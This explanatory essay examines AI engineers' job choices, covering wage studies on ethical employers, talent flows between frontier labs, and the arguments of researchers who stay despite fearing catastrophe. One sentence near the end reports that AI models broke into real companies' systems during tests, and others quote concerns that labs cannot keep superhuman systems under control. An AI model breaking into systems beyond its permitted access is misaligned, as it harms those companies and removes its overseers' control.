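In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) recruited people for short-term jobs in two online labour marketplaces, told a random selection of them about the employer's social responsibility, and recorded the payment each person was willing to accept. The marketplaces were Elance, where freelancers such as designers and programmers found work, and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for small sums.

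In the first experiment, the message lowered wage requests only slightly on average, but the highest performers gave up the extra pay they would otherwise have demanded. In the second, people who learned about the employer's social responsibility submitted bids 44% lower.

Random assignment means that the message caused the difference, but conscience is only one possible reason. Columbia Business School quotes Burbano as saying that "even purely self-interested individuals prefer socially responsible employers", because they expect a company that treats the community well to treat its workers well too. That expectation matters a good deal to a freelancer who is afraid of not being paid, but it should matter less to an engineer with a contract and several other offers. Bidders may also have bid low because they expected a popular employer to attract more competitors. And a person who gives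 up $44 once might not give up 44% of a salary for years.

Swedish pay records show what people accept over whole careers. *The Sustainability Wage Gap* (Krueger, Metzger and Wu, 2026) combines records of Sweden's private-sector workforce from 2001 to 2017 with ratings from 300 people, recruited online, of how environmentally sustainable they considered 95 sectors of the economy. The study concentrates on men because Swedish military enlistment tests measured their cognitive and other skills. It compares similar workers in the same narrowly defined occupation and year, such as an accountant in a sustainable sector and an accountant elsewhere.

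Workers in the highest-rated fifth of sectors earned about 8% less. In occupations found in almost every sector, the gap was about 13%. Among people who had worked in both kinds of sector, it was about 5%, and it was similar for those who switched around the time of a mass layoff, when they had less control over the timing.

Krueger and colleagues tested rival explanations for the lower pay in clean sectors. If these sectors offered better careers, pay should catch up over time, but a substantial gap remained even after ten years with an employer. Workers there also didn't have shorter hours, as would be expected if the jobs were easier. Within the same industry, companies with the best environmental ratings paid about 4% less than their peers. Companies also paid higher wages in years when they received bad publicity about their environmental, social or governance record.

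This is strong evidence that cleaner employers pay less, but weaker evidence of why. Krueger and colleagues say that no single test is decisive. The people who rated the sectors were mostly young, did not have to be Swedish, and did so in 2021, after all the wages in the data had been paid. Clean sectors could also attract workers for some unmeasured reason. The gap of 5% to 10% is still a useful benchmark because it comes from real careers across a country's private workforce rather than from volunteers.

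### Does work that people consider immoral pay more?

Schneider and colleagues studied whether people earn more in industries seen as immoral, using wages from the Swiss Labour Force Survey for 2010 to 2016 and separate ratings of how immoral people considered various industries. In one version, they chose the industries themselves, including tobacco, weapons and gambling, and had 177 students rate them. Wages were 14.8% higher for each increase of one standard deviation in perceived immorality, a typical-sized difference between industries. Because their choice of industries could have biased that result, they then had research assistants who did not know the study's purpose choose 50 industries. This gave lower and probably more reliable premiums of 7.4% with ratings from students and 9.1% with ratings from a broadly representative sample of the Swiss public.

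Industries differ in many ways besides morality, so Schneider and colleagues also built artificial labour markets that differed only in the morality of the work. In the first experiment, 240 participants competed in groups of six for jobs over 15 rounds. The job was to recommend one of ten options to a client. The recommended option was harmless in some markets, but in others the worker had to recommend the one option that would cost the client money and take a child's malaria treatment out of a donation to UNICEF, while assuring the client that it was the best choice. Both kinds of job took the same effort, and participants could see one another's photographs and employment records.

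Wages for the harmless job approached 2.90 Swiss francs, the level expected in theory if people care only about money. Wages for the dishonest job were about 2.6 francs higher on average, and the difference did not shrink as participants watched others make a lot of money.

Before the market opened, everyone played a game in which they could lie for money at someone else's expense. Those who lied went on to apply for the dishonest job 91% of the time, compared with 62% for everyone else. When the job was harmless, nearly everybody applied. As the model predicts, the objectionable jobs went to the people who minded them least.

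Someone might refuse a harmful job to prevent the harm or to avoid causing it herself. A second experiment, with 354 participants, separated these motives. The objectionable job involved spreading a false statement about gun deaths and moving money from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association, an American gun-rights group. If a participant refused, a computer worker took the job, so refusing prevented nothing. Anyone who took the job could also pay 0.20 francs to reduce the amount moved. A participant who cared only about the outcome should therefore have taken the job and paid to reduce the transfer.

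Even so, the more honest participants applied for the objectionable job less often, 79% of the time compared with 97% for the others. Wages for that job were about half a franc higher than for an equivalent job that moved money the other way. Schneider and colleagues conclude that people dislike taking part in work that others consider immoral, even when their absence changes nothing. According to the replaceability argument, refusing a job changes little because someone else will do it. Some people refuse such jobs anyway, whatever the argument's ethical merits.

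When scrupulous people refuse to work in an objectionable industry, it may lose those most inclined to limit its harm. Participants who had been honest in the lying game chose the less harmful option in 40% of cases once hired, compared with 16% for the rest. Yet workers in the objectionable job paid to do the right thing more often than workers in the virtuous one, by 17 percentage points. Schneider and colleagues did not expect this, and suggest that higher wages made a good deed easier to afford or that people were trying to make up for their work.

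Pay for the virtuous job was almost the same as pay for a neutral one, which does not fit well with the idea that workers give up money for a noble mission. Burbano's freelancers may have accepted less because they expected fair treatment, and the Swedish gap could reflect a dislike of dirty industries as much as an attraction to clean ones. This evidence suggests that distaste for harmful work affects companies' wage bills more than idealism does. However, the laboratory stakes were only a few francs, and the participants came from a university subject pool.

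### How far this applies to AI engineers

None of the wage studies isolates AI engineers, and Aiken and colleagues did not ask AI professionals about pay. The general findings suggest that most engineers would take the $600,000 offer over the $450,000 one. A discount of 5% to 10% from $600,000 is $30,000 to $60,000, and a premium of 7.4% to 14.8% on $450,000 is roughly $33,000 to $67,000. Both ranges are far below the $150,000 gap between the offers.

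But these percentages come from people on ordinary incomes. An engineer who already earns several hundred thousand dollars may feel the loss of another $100,000 less than a teacher would feel the loss of $5,000. Schneider and colleagues found that workers more often paid to reduce harm when market wages were higher, which fits the idea that people will give up more money to act on their conscience as they get richer. An engineer who has taken on a mortgage to match her salary, though, may not feel rich.

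People largely agree about tobacco, and in the Swiss study, students and the general public gave very similar ratings to the same industries. There is no such agreement about frontier labs, which one engineer may regard as reckless and another as the best hope of making the technology safe. The first would want extra pay to join, while the second might accept less. The market pay gap could therefore be positive, negative or zero, and no one could infer from it how strongly either engineer feels.

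The large supply of engineers also helps the labs. Anthropic employs about 5,300 people in total, a tiny fraction of the world's technical workforce. Even if nine in ten qualified engineers refused to work there, the remaining tenth might be enough to fill most jobs without the lab having to raise pay to overcome moral objections.

That may not hold for rare skills. If only 50 people can do a particular job, 30 of them object to it and companies need 25, companies have to persuade at least five of the objectors. Some evidence also suggests that the most sought-after workers care more than others. In Burbano's study, top performers responded most to the message about social responsibility. Sauermann and Roach found that scientists who rated their own ability highly put a higher price on publishing. *The Sustainability Wage Gap* (Krueger, Metzger and Wu, 2021), an earlier version of the Swedish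 study, found a larger wage gap for highly skilled workers. These studies cover different values and professions, so the pattern is only suggestive, but it implies that a bad reputation could deter a lab's best candidates more than the rest.

The type of harm may matter most. In the experiments, a worker knew what harm the job could do, while an engineer who speeds up a training run has to guess. Schneider and colleagues mention concern about what other people think as one possible source of reluctance. If so, engineers may be more reluctant to work on surveillance or weapons contracts, which friends and family already understand, than on work with a disputed risk of catastrophe. An engineer could believe there is a 10% chance of disaster and feel little shame about her job because nobody she knows thinks it shameful.

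A choice experiment could put a dollar value on engineers' concern about safety by estimating how much salary and the employer's safety record each add to a job offer's appeal. If an extra $10,000 a year adds 0.05 points and a good safety record adds 0.40, the record is worth eight times as much, or $80,000 a year. Researchers would also have to report how answers vary. The average would be $80,000 if every engineer wanted about that much extra to work for a lab with a poor record, but also if half wanted $160,000 and half wanted nothing. In the second case, a lab that needs only a small part of the profession could hire from the half who want nothing extra and ignore the others when it sets pay.

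## What do moves between AI companies show?

No one has yet run that experiment on lab engineers, so the nearest substitute is the record of which labs they leave and which they join. The best-known figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. It found that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. A move from OpenAI to Anthropic was also eight times as likely as a move in the opposite direction, and between DeepMind and Anthropic the ratio was nearly 11 to 1.

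Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, reportedly because they thought OpenAI was scaling up its technology without enough safeguards (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). Engineers who move to Anthropic may share that concern, but several other explanations fit the figures as well.

### How the counting works

SignalFire has no access to employment records and infers careers from public profiles. Its retention figures rely on LinkedIn pages, which people write about themselves. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) describes one version of the method. Its researchers decide which jobs count as AI work, put each person's jobs in order, and record a move whenever two consecutive jobs are at companies with different ultimate owners. They date the move to the start of the new job.

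The figures contain errors because some people update their profiles late or have none. DeepMind reportedly holds some researchers to noncompete clauses, which keep them on full salary for six to twelve months but bar them from joining a rival. These researchers have already decided to leave, but their profiles may still list DeepMind as their employer, so the 78% could be too high. Meta's 64% covers the whole company, because its AI staff have no separate LinkedIn page.

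Anthropic's 80% retention rate describes very few people. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* says it covers those hired between 2021 and early 2023. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reports that Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 over one year, apparently 2023. If the group covered by the rate numbered about 100, Anthropic's lead over DeepMind amounts to two people. Its 13-point lead over OpenAI is harder to dismiss, but is also based on a small, early workforce.

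SignalFire (2026) looked at the labs again in June 2026, but reported on the kinds of staff they employ and gave no new figures for retention or moves between labs. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes a newer analysis by Zeki Data, a British firm. Zeki used public information on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. It excluded managers, interns and customer-facing staff, so its sample is close to the rank and file, except that it lacks deployment engineers.

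Zeki's count of arrivals for each departure can be set beside a similar one that SignalFire made in August 2025, which OODA Loop relayed.

| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Engineers hired per engineer lost (SignalFire, 2025) | Research and engineering arrivals per departure (Zeki, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.68 | 22 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 2.18 | 5.7 |
| Meta | 64% | 2.07 | 3 |
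| Google DeepMind | 78% | 1.17 (all of Google) | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |

The two firms put Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in the same order but differ widely on the size of Anthropic's lead. They counted different jobs over different periods, which may explain some of the gap between 2.68 and 22. Another firm using online profiles would probably get a different ratio again. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge*, the report behind the 2025 hiring ratios, left new AI labs out of its long-term retention analysis because their histories were too short.

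### Adjusting an 8-to-1 flow

More engineers can move in one direction than the other even if they don't prefer either employer, because one company has more people to lose or more jobs to offer. To take an invented example, suppose OpenAI has 2,000 engineers and Anthropic has 500, and that in one year 80 engineers move from OpenAI to Anthropic and 10 move the other way. The flow is 8 to 1, but the 80 are 4% of OpenAI's engineers and the 10 are 2% of Anthropic's, so an engineer at OpenAI was only twice as likely to switch.

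Openings matter as well. Suppose that OpenAI hired 800 engineers that year and Anthropic hired 400. Anthropic's engineers then had twice as many openings to move to, and still fewer of them moved. Counted per engineer and per opening, the ratio is

(80 ÷ (2,000 × 400)) ÷ (10 ÷ (500 × 800)) = 4.

The adjusted flow is 4 to 1. Anthropic hired 0.8 engineers for each one it already had and OpenAI hired 0.4, so Anthropic was hiring twice as fast for its size, and dividing the unadjusted ratio of 8 by 2 also gives 4. Faster hiring relative to size makes a flow lopsided, but a difference in size alone does not. A company four times as large has four times as many people to lose, but if it hires at the same rate, it also has four times as many jobs to offer.

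According to Zeki's figures, research and engineering headcount has grown since 2022 by about 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at DeepMind. A company that grows by a fraction *g* while hiring *r* people for each one it loses must hire *g* × *r* ÷ (*r* − 1) people per existing employee. This gives a rough estimate of 1.6 at Anthropic and 1.2 at OpenAI. Anthropic's faster hiring would therefore by itself produce a flow of roughly 1.35 to 1, which leaves a ratio of 6 to 1 that needs another explanation.

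Anthropic's growth explains far more of DeepMind's losses than of OpenAI's, although DeepMind's look worse before adjusting for hiring rates. DeepMind's arrivals for each departure fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026, which implies 0.3 to 0.54 hires per existing employee. Anthropic was therefore hiring three to five times as fast for its size. Adjusting for that difference reduces the 11-to-1 flow from DeepMind to Anthropic to between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

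These estimates combine two firms' data from different years. They also assume that SignalFire was comparing numbers of people. "Eight times likelier" could instead compare each engineer's chance of moving, which already accounts for the size of each workforce. In the invented example, an 8-to-1 difference in chances would become 16 to 1 after adjusting for openings. SignalFire did not publish the underlying counts, and small counts would make the ratio unreliable. If only eight engineers went one way and one came back, a second returner would have halved the ratio. Even so, growth probably doesn't explain most of the flow from OpenAI.

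### Meta's offers in the summer of 2025

In the summer of 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, personally made offers to researchers at rival labs to staff a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta's competitors did the most to spread the figure most people remember, $100 million. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that June that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of that size. Lucas Beyer, who left OpenAI for Meta that month, denied on social media that he and his colleagues had received one. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was proud of employees who had turned down $100 million. Both executives had reason to make the offers sound enormous, because a huge sum suggests that the people who left did so for money and that those who stayed were loyal.

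Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026) lists 41 publicly reported moves between seven frontier labs from January 2025 to August 2026. Of these, 24 were to Meta, mostly in June and July 2025. Thirteen researchers joined Meta in June alone, including Beyer and the rest of OpenAI's three-person Zurich office. The list is useful for names and dates, but it includes only moves that made the news, and ordinary engineers' moves seldom do.

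Much less is known about the people who declined Meta's offers, partly because most accounts come from their employer. *'We Don't Negotiate'* (Shibu, 2025) reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic's mission had inspired many of them to stay. He refused to match the offers, arguing that nobody should earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague because Zuckerberg happened to pick their name.

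Employees who stayed at Anthropic also stood to gain financially. The company was then close to raising funds at a valuation of $170 billion. By the end of May 2026 investors valued it at $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). An employee with $20 million of shares at the first valuation would have had about $113 million at the second, before any dilution from new shares. She could not have known in 2025 that the valuation would rise that much, but she might have expected a good part of the increase. Turning down Meta therefore doesn't show whether someone stayed out of conviction or as an investment.

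*Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI responded by offering more stock than its competitors, paying retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million and letting new employees' stock options vest sooner. Employees who leave lose any equity that hasn't vested, so slow vesting can keep people who would rather work elsewhere. Faster vesting attracts recruits but also frees them to leave sooner.

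Several of Meta's expensive recruits soon left, some for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). The offers were large enough to make them move, but other things evidently mattered once they arrived.

### Did engineers move for safety?

Some people have changed companies over safety. Jan Leike, a well-known safety researcher, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024 and complained when he left that OpenAI put "shiny products" first. But because he worked on safety, his reasons are a poor guide to those of an engineer who speeds up training runs.

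The main evidence for a wider safety motive comes from Anthropic itself. In SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025), Nick Lewis, an Anthropic recruiter, says that the company turns away even top candidates who don't share its mission, and that every candidate has an interview about culture and values. The interview probably keeps out some people who care only about pay, but the rest learn from it to give the mission as their reason for joining. Amodei seems less sure that the screening works, since a source told Axios that he had expressed concern about recruits coming for the money.

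By the logic of compensating differentials, a move is better evidence of conscience when the engineer gives something up to make it. Moving to Anthropic no longer involves an obvious sacrifice. The company's staff costs exceed $100,000 per person per month, according to *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026). That figure is the company's expense rather than anyone's salary, but it does not suggest that employees are accepting low pay on principle.

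Other destinations also fit badly with a safety motive. Zeki found that 25% of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Few people would choose Meta for its caution, yet it attracted almost as many as Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that three founding members of Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up, returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Lilian Weng, another of its founders, reportedly followed in the summer to work on AI that improves itself, the kind of research that most alarms people who fear losing control of AI.

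Five current and former DeepMind employees who discussed the departures with Nolan mentioned rivals' cash, the chance to get shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public, low morale, and frustration with Google's position in the AI race. She doesn't list safety among the reasons. Research freedom may be another factor. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had begun to hold back some sensitive papers for six months, and a former engineer complained that people who had joined a research lab "were suddenly asked to build products for Google". That could explain why people left DeepMind, but it hardly explains why they chose OpenAI, which also builds products.

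Location helps to explain why there are so many moves, but not their direction. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so an engineer can switch in either direction without moving house. Product quality does favour Anthropic. SignalFire points out that Claude was becoming a favourite among developers, and engineers like to work on tools they use. Friendship may also matter, because Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and had many contacts there. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-prediction system AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon did the same.

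So safety could explain part of the flow from OpenAI, where growth leaves the most unexplained, but so could shares, products and friends. Even a correct guess about someone's motive may soon be out of date. Jacob Coxon, who worked on making models more capable, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in May 2026. He resigned four months later, frightened of future models, according to *顶尖AI研究员纷纷离职* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese account of interviews in *New York* magazine. A database of profiles would record him as a gain for Anthropic and then as a loss.

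### Evidence that could separate the motives

Data on the offers people rejected would be the most informative, as it was in Stern's study of biologists. SignalFire reports that 88% of people offered technical jobs at Anthropic accept, but it doesn't report what other offers they had. The acceptance rate for sales and marketing jobs is higher, at 95%. This could mean that Anthropic's salespeople care more about safety than its engineers do, but other explanations seem more likely.

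In exit interviews, companies ask employees directly why they are leaving. But companies rarely publish these interviews, and an employee who wants a reference has little reason to be blunt.

Timing is more promising because researchers could study it from outside the companies. They would compare moves before and after a safety controversy, using moves to another company to account for general discontent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 engineers left OpenAI for Anthropic and 10 left for Meta in the six months before a controversy at OpenAI, and that 24 left for Anthropic and 15 for Meta in the six months after it. Departures to Meta rose by half, so about 15 engineers would probably have gone to Anthropic anyway. The other nine are a rough estimate of the controversy's effect. The comparison fails if Anthropic opened a large new team in the same months, and noncompete clauses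 could delay the moves.

The published tallies do not compare how often safety staff and other staff leave. The closest evidence is a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, who said in August 2024 that nearly half of the company's staff working on long-term risks had left (Nolan, 2025). SignalFire's figures imply that about a third of all OpenAI recruits left within two years. This suggests that safety staff were more likely to leave, but Kokotajlo is a critic of the company, the two figures cover different periods, and he was describing specialists rather than ordinary engineers.

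Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 is another test of employees' motives. Its employees reportedly hold shares worth $232 billion (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*), an average of about $44 million each, though the earliest employees presumably hold far more than the typical one. In *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, published the day trading began, Palazzolo asked whether they would now leave. If employees stay after their shares have vested and they are free to sell, they weren't just waiting for the money, although they may simply enjoy the work. Departures will be harder to interpret, since a newly rich engineer might retire, start a company, or quit to give her fortune to AI safety.

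## Why do people with doubts keep building AI?

Most people with doubts probably stay in their jobs, so studying job moves teaches us little about them. In 2022 Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the risks of advanced systems. Some months later, about half said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but far fewer had done anything new at work.

People's reasons for continuing to build AI depend on what they fear. Engineers who worry about everyday harms often say the decision belongs to someone else. Some who fear catastrophe accept a share of the responsibility but believe they can do more good by staying.

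### Who is responsible for everyday harms?

For *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, Orr and Davis (2020) interviewed 21 people in Australia, seven each from universities, government and private companies. Their projects included government chatbots, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. All of them recognised ethics as a critical part of their work. But they saw themselves as intermediaries, with more powerful people setting the goals beforehand and users and machines shaping the effects afterwards.

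Many practitioners considered the law first. One in the public sector said that organisations first ask whether something is legal, whereas ethics is "so nebulous that it's nice to think about". Others relied on their employer's values, including one who praised a "highly, highly ethical company" but couldn't remember what the letters in its motto stood for. Clients and senior executives made the final decisions. One practitioner described data scientists who are told to maximise profit or clicks without moral guidance, and end up with adverts on a neo-Nazi site that nobody wanted to support.

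Practitioners also passed responsibility to whoever used the product. One compared a technology provider to a gun maker, who doesn't fire the gun. Another imagined explaining a death from a medical system's error by saying that the team had followed the right process and the system was very complicated.

These reasons are partly true, but they understate how much practitioners decide for themselves. One told Orr and Davis that there is always someone "telling you what to do, not how to do it". Clients seldom understand the algorithms well enough to check them. Another practitioner said a task might deserve a week but would get an afternoon. Deciding how long to spend on testing can be an ethical choice, and engineers often make it without asking anyone.

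Another common reason is that an engineer builds only one part of a system. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 practitioners, many of whom saw questions about harm as outside their power or responsibility. According to a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the participants ranged from people who label data to people who build finished products. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the finding as people taking responsibility only for the components they directly control. The Montreal summary compares this to Nike, which at first disowned sweatshop conditions because a subcontractor ran the sweatshops.

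Someone who labels photographs may not know which product will use them, and the product's maker may be unable to check how they were labelled. Both have a reasonable excuse, but nobody examines the whole system. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls this a "nobody's fault" environment. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes the same problem within a single organisation, where so many teams and managers share responsibility that no one has to answer for a bad outcome.

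But each person's responsibility does not shrink as more people become involved. Suppose a data labeller, a model builder and an app developer all work on a biased hiring model, and each has an independent 50% chance of noticing the bias if they look for it. The bias gets through one time in eight if all three look, but every time if each leaves it to the others.

Engineers seem to take responsibility more personally when they can picture the victim. In *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), developers thought of harm mainly as physical injury, and one who worked on healthcare felt directly responsible for some users' well-being. Most developers thought of responsibility in terms of contracts, customer relations and regulation. Even those committed to preventing harm left the main responsibility with users.

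All these interviews took place before ChatGPT's release, with small groups of volunteers, and mostly concern everyday harms. An engineer who expects a catastrophe can't leave the problem to users as easily, because she would be among the victims.

### One researcher who left and several who stayed

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns general abilities from huge amounts of data, at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly. The Philadelphia Inquirer's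 *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he also called on other staff to rethink their work.

Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he kept his equity in OpenAI. Mills (2026) interviewed him for *Scoop* the next day. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he was afraid it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners.

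Several people who stayed agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. (*‘Gambling with our lives’*, a CNN report by Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman (2026), gives his figure as under 10%, but Nolan quotes his post directly.) He added that Anthropic was not clearly on track to have a plan for keeping superhuman systems under control. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

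The blogger paddo reports in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

Hubinger and Marks lead safety teams, so they do not represent ordinary engineers. Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", which would mean that the rank and file at the labs worry less than their senior colleagues. This is only his impression.

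Because people broadly agree about the danger, paddo concludes that the real dispute is over who gets to control the technology. But they can also disagree about whether leaving reduces the danger. Those who stay generally argue that someone else would do their job, that careful people should lead the field, that insiders have influence, or that the benefits are worth the risk.

### Would someone else do the job?

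The replaceability argument is partly an economic claim. When an engineer refuses a job, the shortage pushes pay up slightly. Higher pay attracts some new applicants but also leads companies to employ fewer people. In a simple labour market, one refusal reduces employment by

*d* ÷ (*s* + *d*)

of a job. Here *d*, the elasticity of demand, is the percentage by which companies cut the number of engineers they want when pay rises by 1%, and *s*, the elasticity of supply, is the percentage by which the number of willing engineers grows.

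Suppose 1,000 engineers earn $600,000 each, the elasticity of demand for them is *d* = 0.5, and the elasticity of supply is *s* = 1. If one of them refuses to work, pay has to rise by about 0.067%, or $400, before supply matches demand again. On average, that rise attracts two thirds of a new engineer and reduces companies' demand by a third of an engineer, so three refusals eliminate one job.

The result depends heavily on the two elasticities, which no one has reliably measured for frontier labs.

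| Illustrative case | *s* | *d* | Share of a job lost per refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 1 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Many qualified people would join for slightly more pay | 5 | 0.5 | 9% |
| Very few people have the skill | 0.2 | 0.5 | 71% |
| Companies hire almost regardless of pay | 1 | 0.1 | 9% |

Frontier labs have ample money and attract many applicants, so most of their engineers are probably easy to replace. If a lab already has a queue of suitable people at its current pay, the next person takes the job when an engineer leaves, and the lab's headcount doesn't fall. This argument is weaker for engineers with rare skills, and during the months a replacement needs to learn the work.

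The formula also treats engineers as identical. Companies try to hire the best applicant first, so a replacement will usually be a bit worse. If the replacement in the first example does 80% as much work, each refusal reduces total output by 1 − (2/3 × 0.8), or about 47% of one engineer's output, rather than 33%. Engineers also help their colleagues, for example by reviewing code. If the refusing engineer's help would have added 20% of her own output, and the replacement's help adds half as much, the loss rises to 1.2 − (2/3 × 0.9), or 60%.

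What matters to a worried engineer, though, is harm rather than output. If her work would add harm *h* and a replacement's would add *r*, her decision to take the job changes total harm by

*h* − *r* × *s* ÷ (*s* + *d*).

In the first example, joining reduces harm only if she would do less than two thirds as much harm as her replacement. If she has a rare skill and *s* is 0.2, she would have to do less than 29% as much. "If I don't do it, someone worse will" is therefore a poor justification for the people who are hardest to replace. It works best for ordinary engineers, because when many others could do the job, they need to be only slightly more careful than the next applicant.

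A talented engineer may also do more harm than her replacement because she is better at making models powerful. For a safety researcher, *h* may be negative, meaning her work reduces the danger even if nobody would have replaced her. Hubinger works on alignment and Coxon worked on pretraining, so Hubinger can stay and Coxon can leave without either being inconsistent. A full comparison would also include what the engineer would do instead and what job her replacement would leave.

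Some people reject the argument that they may as well take an objectionable job because it would get done anyway. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but could get a job developing them. If he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take the job. Williams denied that this settles the matter, because the argument gives George's own convictions little weight. Some participants in Schneider and colleagues' Swiss experiment apparently agreed, since they avoided an objectionable job that a computer would otherwise have done.

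### Should careful people lead the field?

Marks says companies keep building despite their fears because of commercial pressure and the worry that "less responsible" competitors would get ahead. The second reason amounts to a replaceability argument for whole companies: if someone is going to build superhuman AI anyway, it should be someone careful.

This argument requires that rivals would go ahead anyway. Coxon told Mills that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helps people justify pressing on. Gold and colleagues point out that China regulates AI, for example by requiring companies to label AI-generated content, although it has resisted the kind of strict rules that would address researchers' fears. Rival American companies are a better reason to expect that the race would continue if any one lab dropped out.

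Working at a lab because it is more careful than its competitors makes sense only if it really is. Staff at several competing labs can believe this about their own employer, but only one lab can be the most careful. Outsiders can't easily check which one is, because much of the evidence is inside the companies.

Finally, a careful lab can make its rivals hurry. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a less careful company working alone would take its time and have a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. If a careful lab joins the race, both rush, and the rival's risk rises to 20%, while the careful lab's is 10%. If each is equally likely to win, the overall risk is still 15%. The careful lab makes the world safer only if its chance of winning is more than half, so being safer than a rival isn't enough to justify racing against it.

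Another reason for safety researchers to work at a leading lab is that they can study the newest models there before release. This reason applies less to an engineer who makes those models more capable. She might say she helps a careful lab stay ahead, but that argument depends on how the lab affects the race between AI labs.

### How much influence do insiders have?

Coxon's resignation got far more attention than earlier ones. By 13 September his first post had 169 million views, compared with 6 million for Jan Leike's resignation post in 2024, according to paddo, who attributes the difference to replies from people still employed at the labs. Readers have more reason to listen to a departing employee's warning if senior colleagues confirm it, because they may otherwise suspect a grudge. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also notes that others had said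 the same thing before Coxon. An exclusive in *The Wall Street Journal*, published 18 minutes before his thread, helped draw attention too. AI models had also recently broken into real companies' systems during tests, which made the warning more believable.

If paddo is right, both leaving and staying mattered. Coxon's departure gave his colleagues an occasion to speak, and their jobs gave their agreement weight. But drawing attention doesn't necessarily change what a company does. Coxon suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, while Amodei proposed a slower pace that would not halt training.

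For an ordinary engineer, influence usually means much smaller things, such as getting another week for tests or insisting that a manager look at an odd result. The practitioners Orr and Davis interviewed had this kind of discretion. Schneider and colleagues found that more honest participants were more likely to limit harm once hired, which also gives some support to staying.

However, such influence only helps if the engineer uses it. An engineer who stays to make her lab safer but never raises an objection may do the same work as a colleague who has no doubts. Others may object less as they get used to the lab, and then their reason for staying no longer holds, even though they still believe it.

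### Are the benefits worth the risk?

Most AI researchers in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey thought that AI's benefits are at least as great as its risks. If AI will cure diseases, more people will die if it is delayed. But a rough calculation shows that it is hard for someone who shares Hubinger's fears to justify haste on these grounds.

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean 6 million more deaths. Extinction would kill all 8 billion people alive, so each percentage point of extinction risk corresponds to 80 million expected deaths. The delay would therefore save more lives than it lost if it reduced the risk by more than 0.075 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.92%. An engineer who puts the total risk at one in 100,000 would conclude that the delay loses more lives than it saves, because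 even removing all of the risk would save only 80,000 expected lives.

To justify pressing on, someone who thinks the risk is around 10% needs to believe that a delay would hardly reduce it, perhaps because a less careful company would use the time to catch up. The case then depends more on competition between companies than on the benefits of AI. It also leaves out consent, because an engineer may accept the gamble for herself, but most of the people she exposes to it have not had a say.

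### Sincere reasons and convenient ones

An engineer with a large salary has a motive to believe that someone else would take her job if she left, but that motive doesn't affect whether the belief is true. Outside evidence is more useful for judging whether it is true than for judging why she believes it.

People paid to build AI have a financial reason to play down its dangers, so Hubinger and Marks are probably sincere when they say that it could kill everyone. Admitting that your employer isn't clearly on track to control its product would be unlikely to help sell it, though sceptics sometimes dismiss such warnings as advertisements for how powerful the product is. Coxon anticipated that charge by writing "This is not a marketing stunt". Hubinger and Marks's belief that they should stay deserves more scrutiny, because it lets them keep their jobs.

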